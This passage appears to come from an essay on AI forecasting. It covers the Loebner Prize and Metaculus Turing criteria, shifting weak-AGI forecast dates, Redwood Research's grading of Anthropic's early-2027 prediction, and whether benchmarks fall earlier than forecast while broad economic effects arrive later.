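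Another problem with the Turing condition is that the Loebner Prize last ran in 2019 and never awarded its silver medal. Metaculus' administrators would have to decide whether some other test is close enough. Metaculus' separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), had a median forecast of 2031 and was resolved as "ambiguous". *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post, argued that the Turing condition was the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent.

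Mantic's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records that the median forecast date for weakly general AI was once 18 October 2025. By July 2026 the median had moved to August 2028, although models had improved enormously. One trader had bet against the earlier date because the criteria include exploring all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and require a single system to pass every test. Neither requirement would necessarily be hard for a 2026 laboratory that set out to meet it, but laboratories gain little from exploring the game, so the date is partly a forecast of when one will decide to try.

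Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a deadline that is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the prediction precise enough to grade, and gave it about a 6 per cent chance under that interpretation. It also credited the company for making a prediction at all.

### Do benchmarks fall early and broad effects come late?

Someone who had watched AI since 2021 might propose a simple rule: machines pass tests sooner than people expect and change the world later than people expect. Here is how it fares:

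| Forecast | What happened | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess champion by 1968 | 1997 | No, the test fell late |
| A century or more for Go | 19 years | Yes |
| 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | Yes |
| Benchmark scores for 2025 | Forecasters overshot | No |
| Any work a man can do, by 1985 | Not yet | Yes |
| More AI propaganda by 2026 | No such rise | Yes |
| AI companies' revenue in *AI 2027* | Ahead of the scenario | No |

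The part about benchmarks is false for the first half-century. It is most accurate from 2021 to 2025, when developers were spending far more on language models every year and forecasters hadn't adjusted. But once forecasters notice they have been too cautious, they raise their forecasts, and the error can disappear or reverse. The overshoot in 2025 may be an example.

The part about broad effects has held up better, and the electric motor is a reason to expect that to continue, since firms need years to reorganise around a new machine. Revenue is the clearest counterexample. It can rise quickly because a customer can subscribe to a model in a minute, without first reorganising. METR's estimate may become another counterexample, because a doubling of the pace of AI research would be a large effect on real work, and it came sooner than METR's own researchers expected. But METR measured that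 pace by test scores. If scores rise faster than performance on the work they are meant to represent, which Naam and Redwood both think possible, the estimate may only be another case of AI passing benchmarks earlier than forecast.

Part of the apparent pattern comes from how people write forecasts. A benchmark has a scoring rule, so a forecast about it comes true as soon as a system gets the predicted score. A forecast that machines will do "any work a man can do" comes true only when they can do every kind of work, so one job they can't do can keep it false for decades after they have taken over most of the others.
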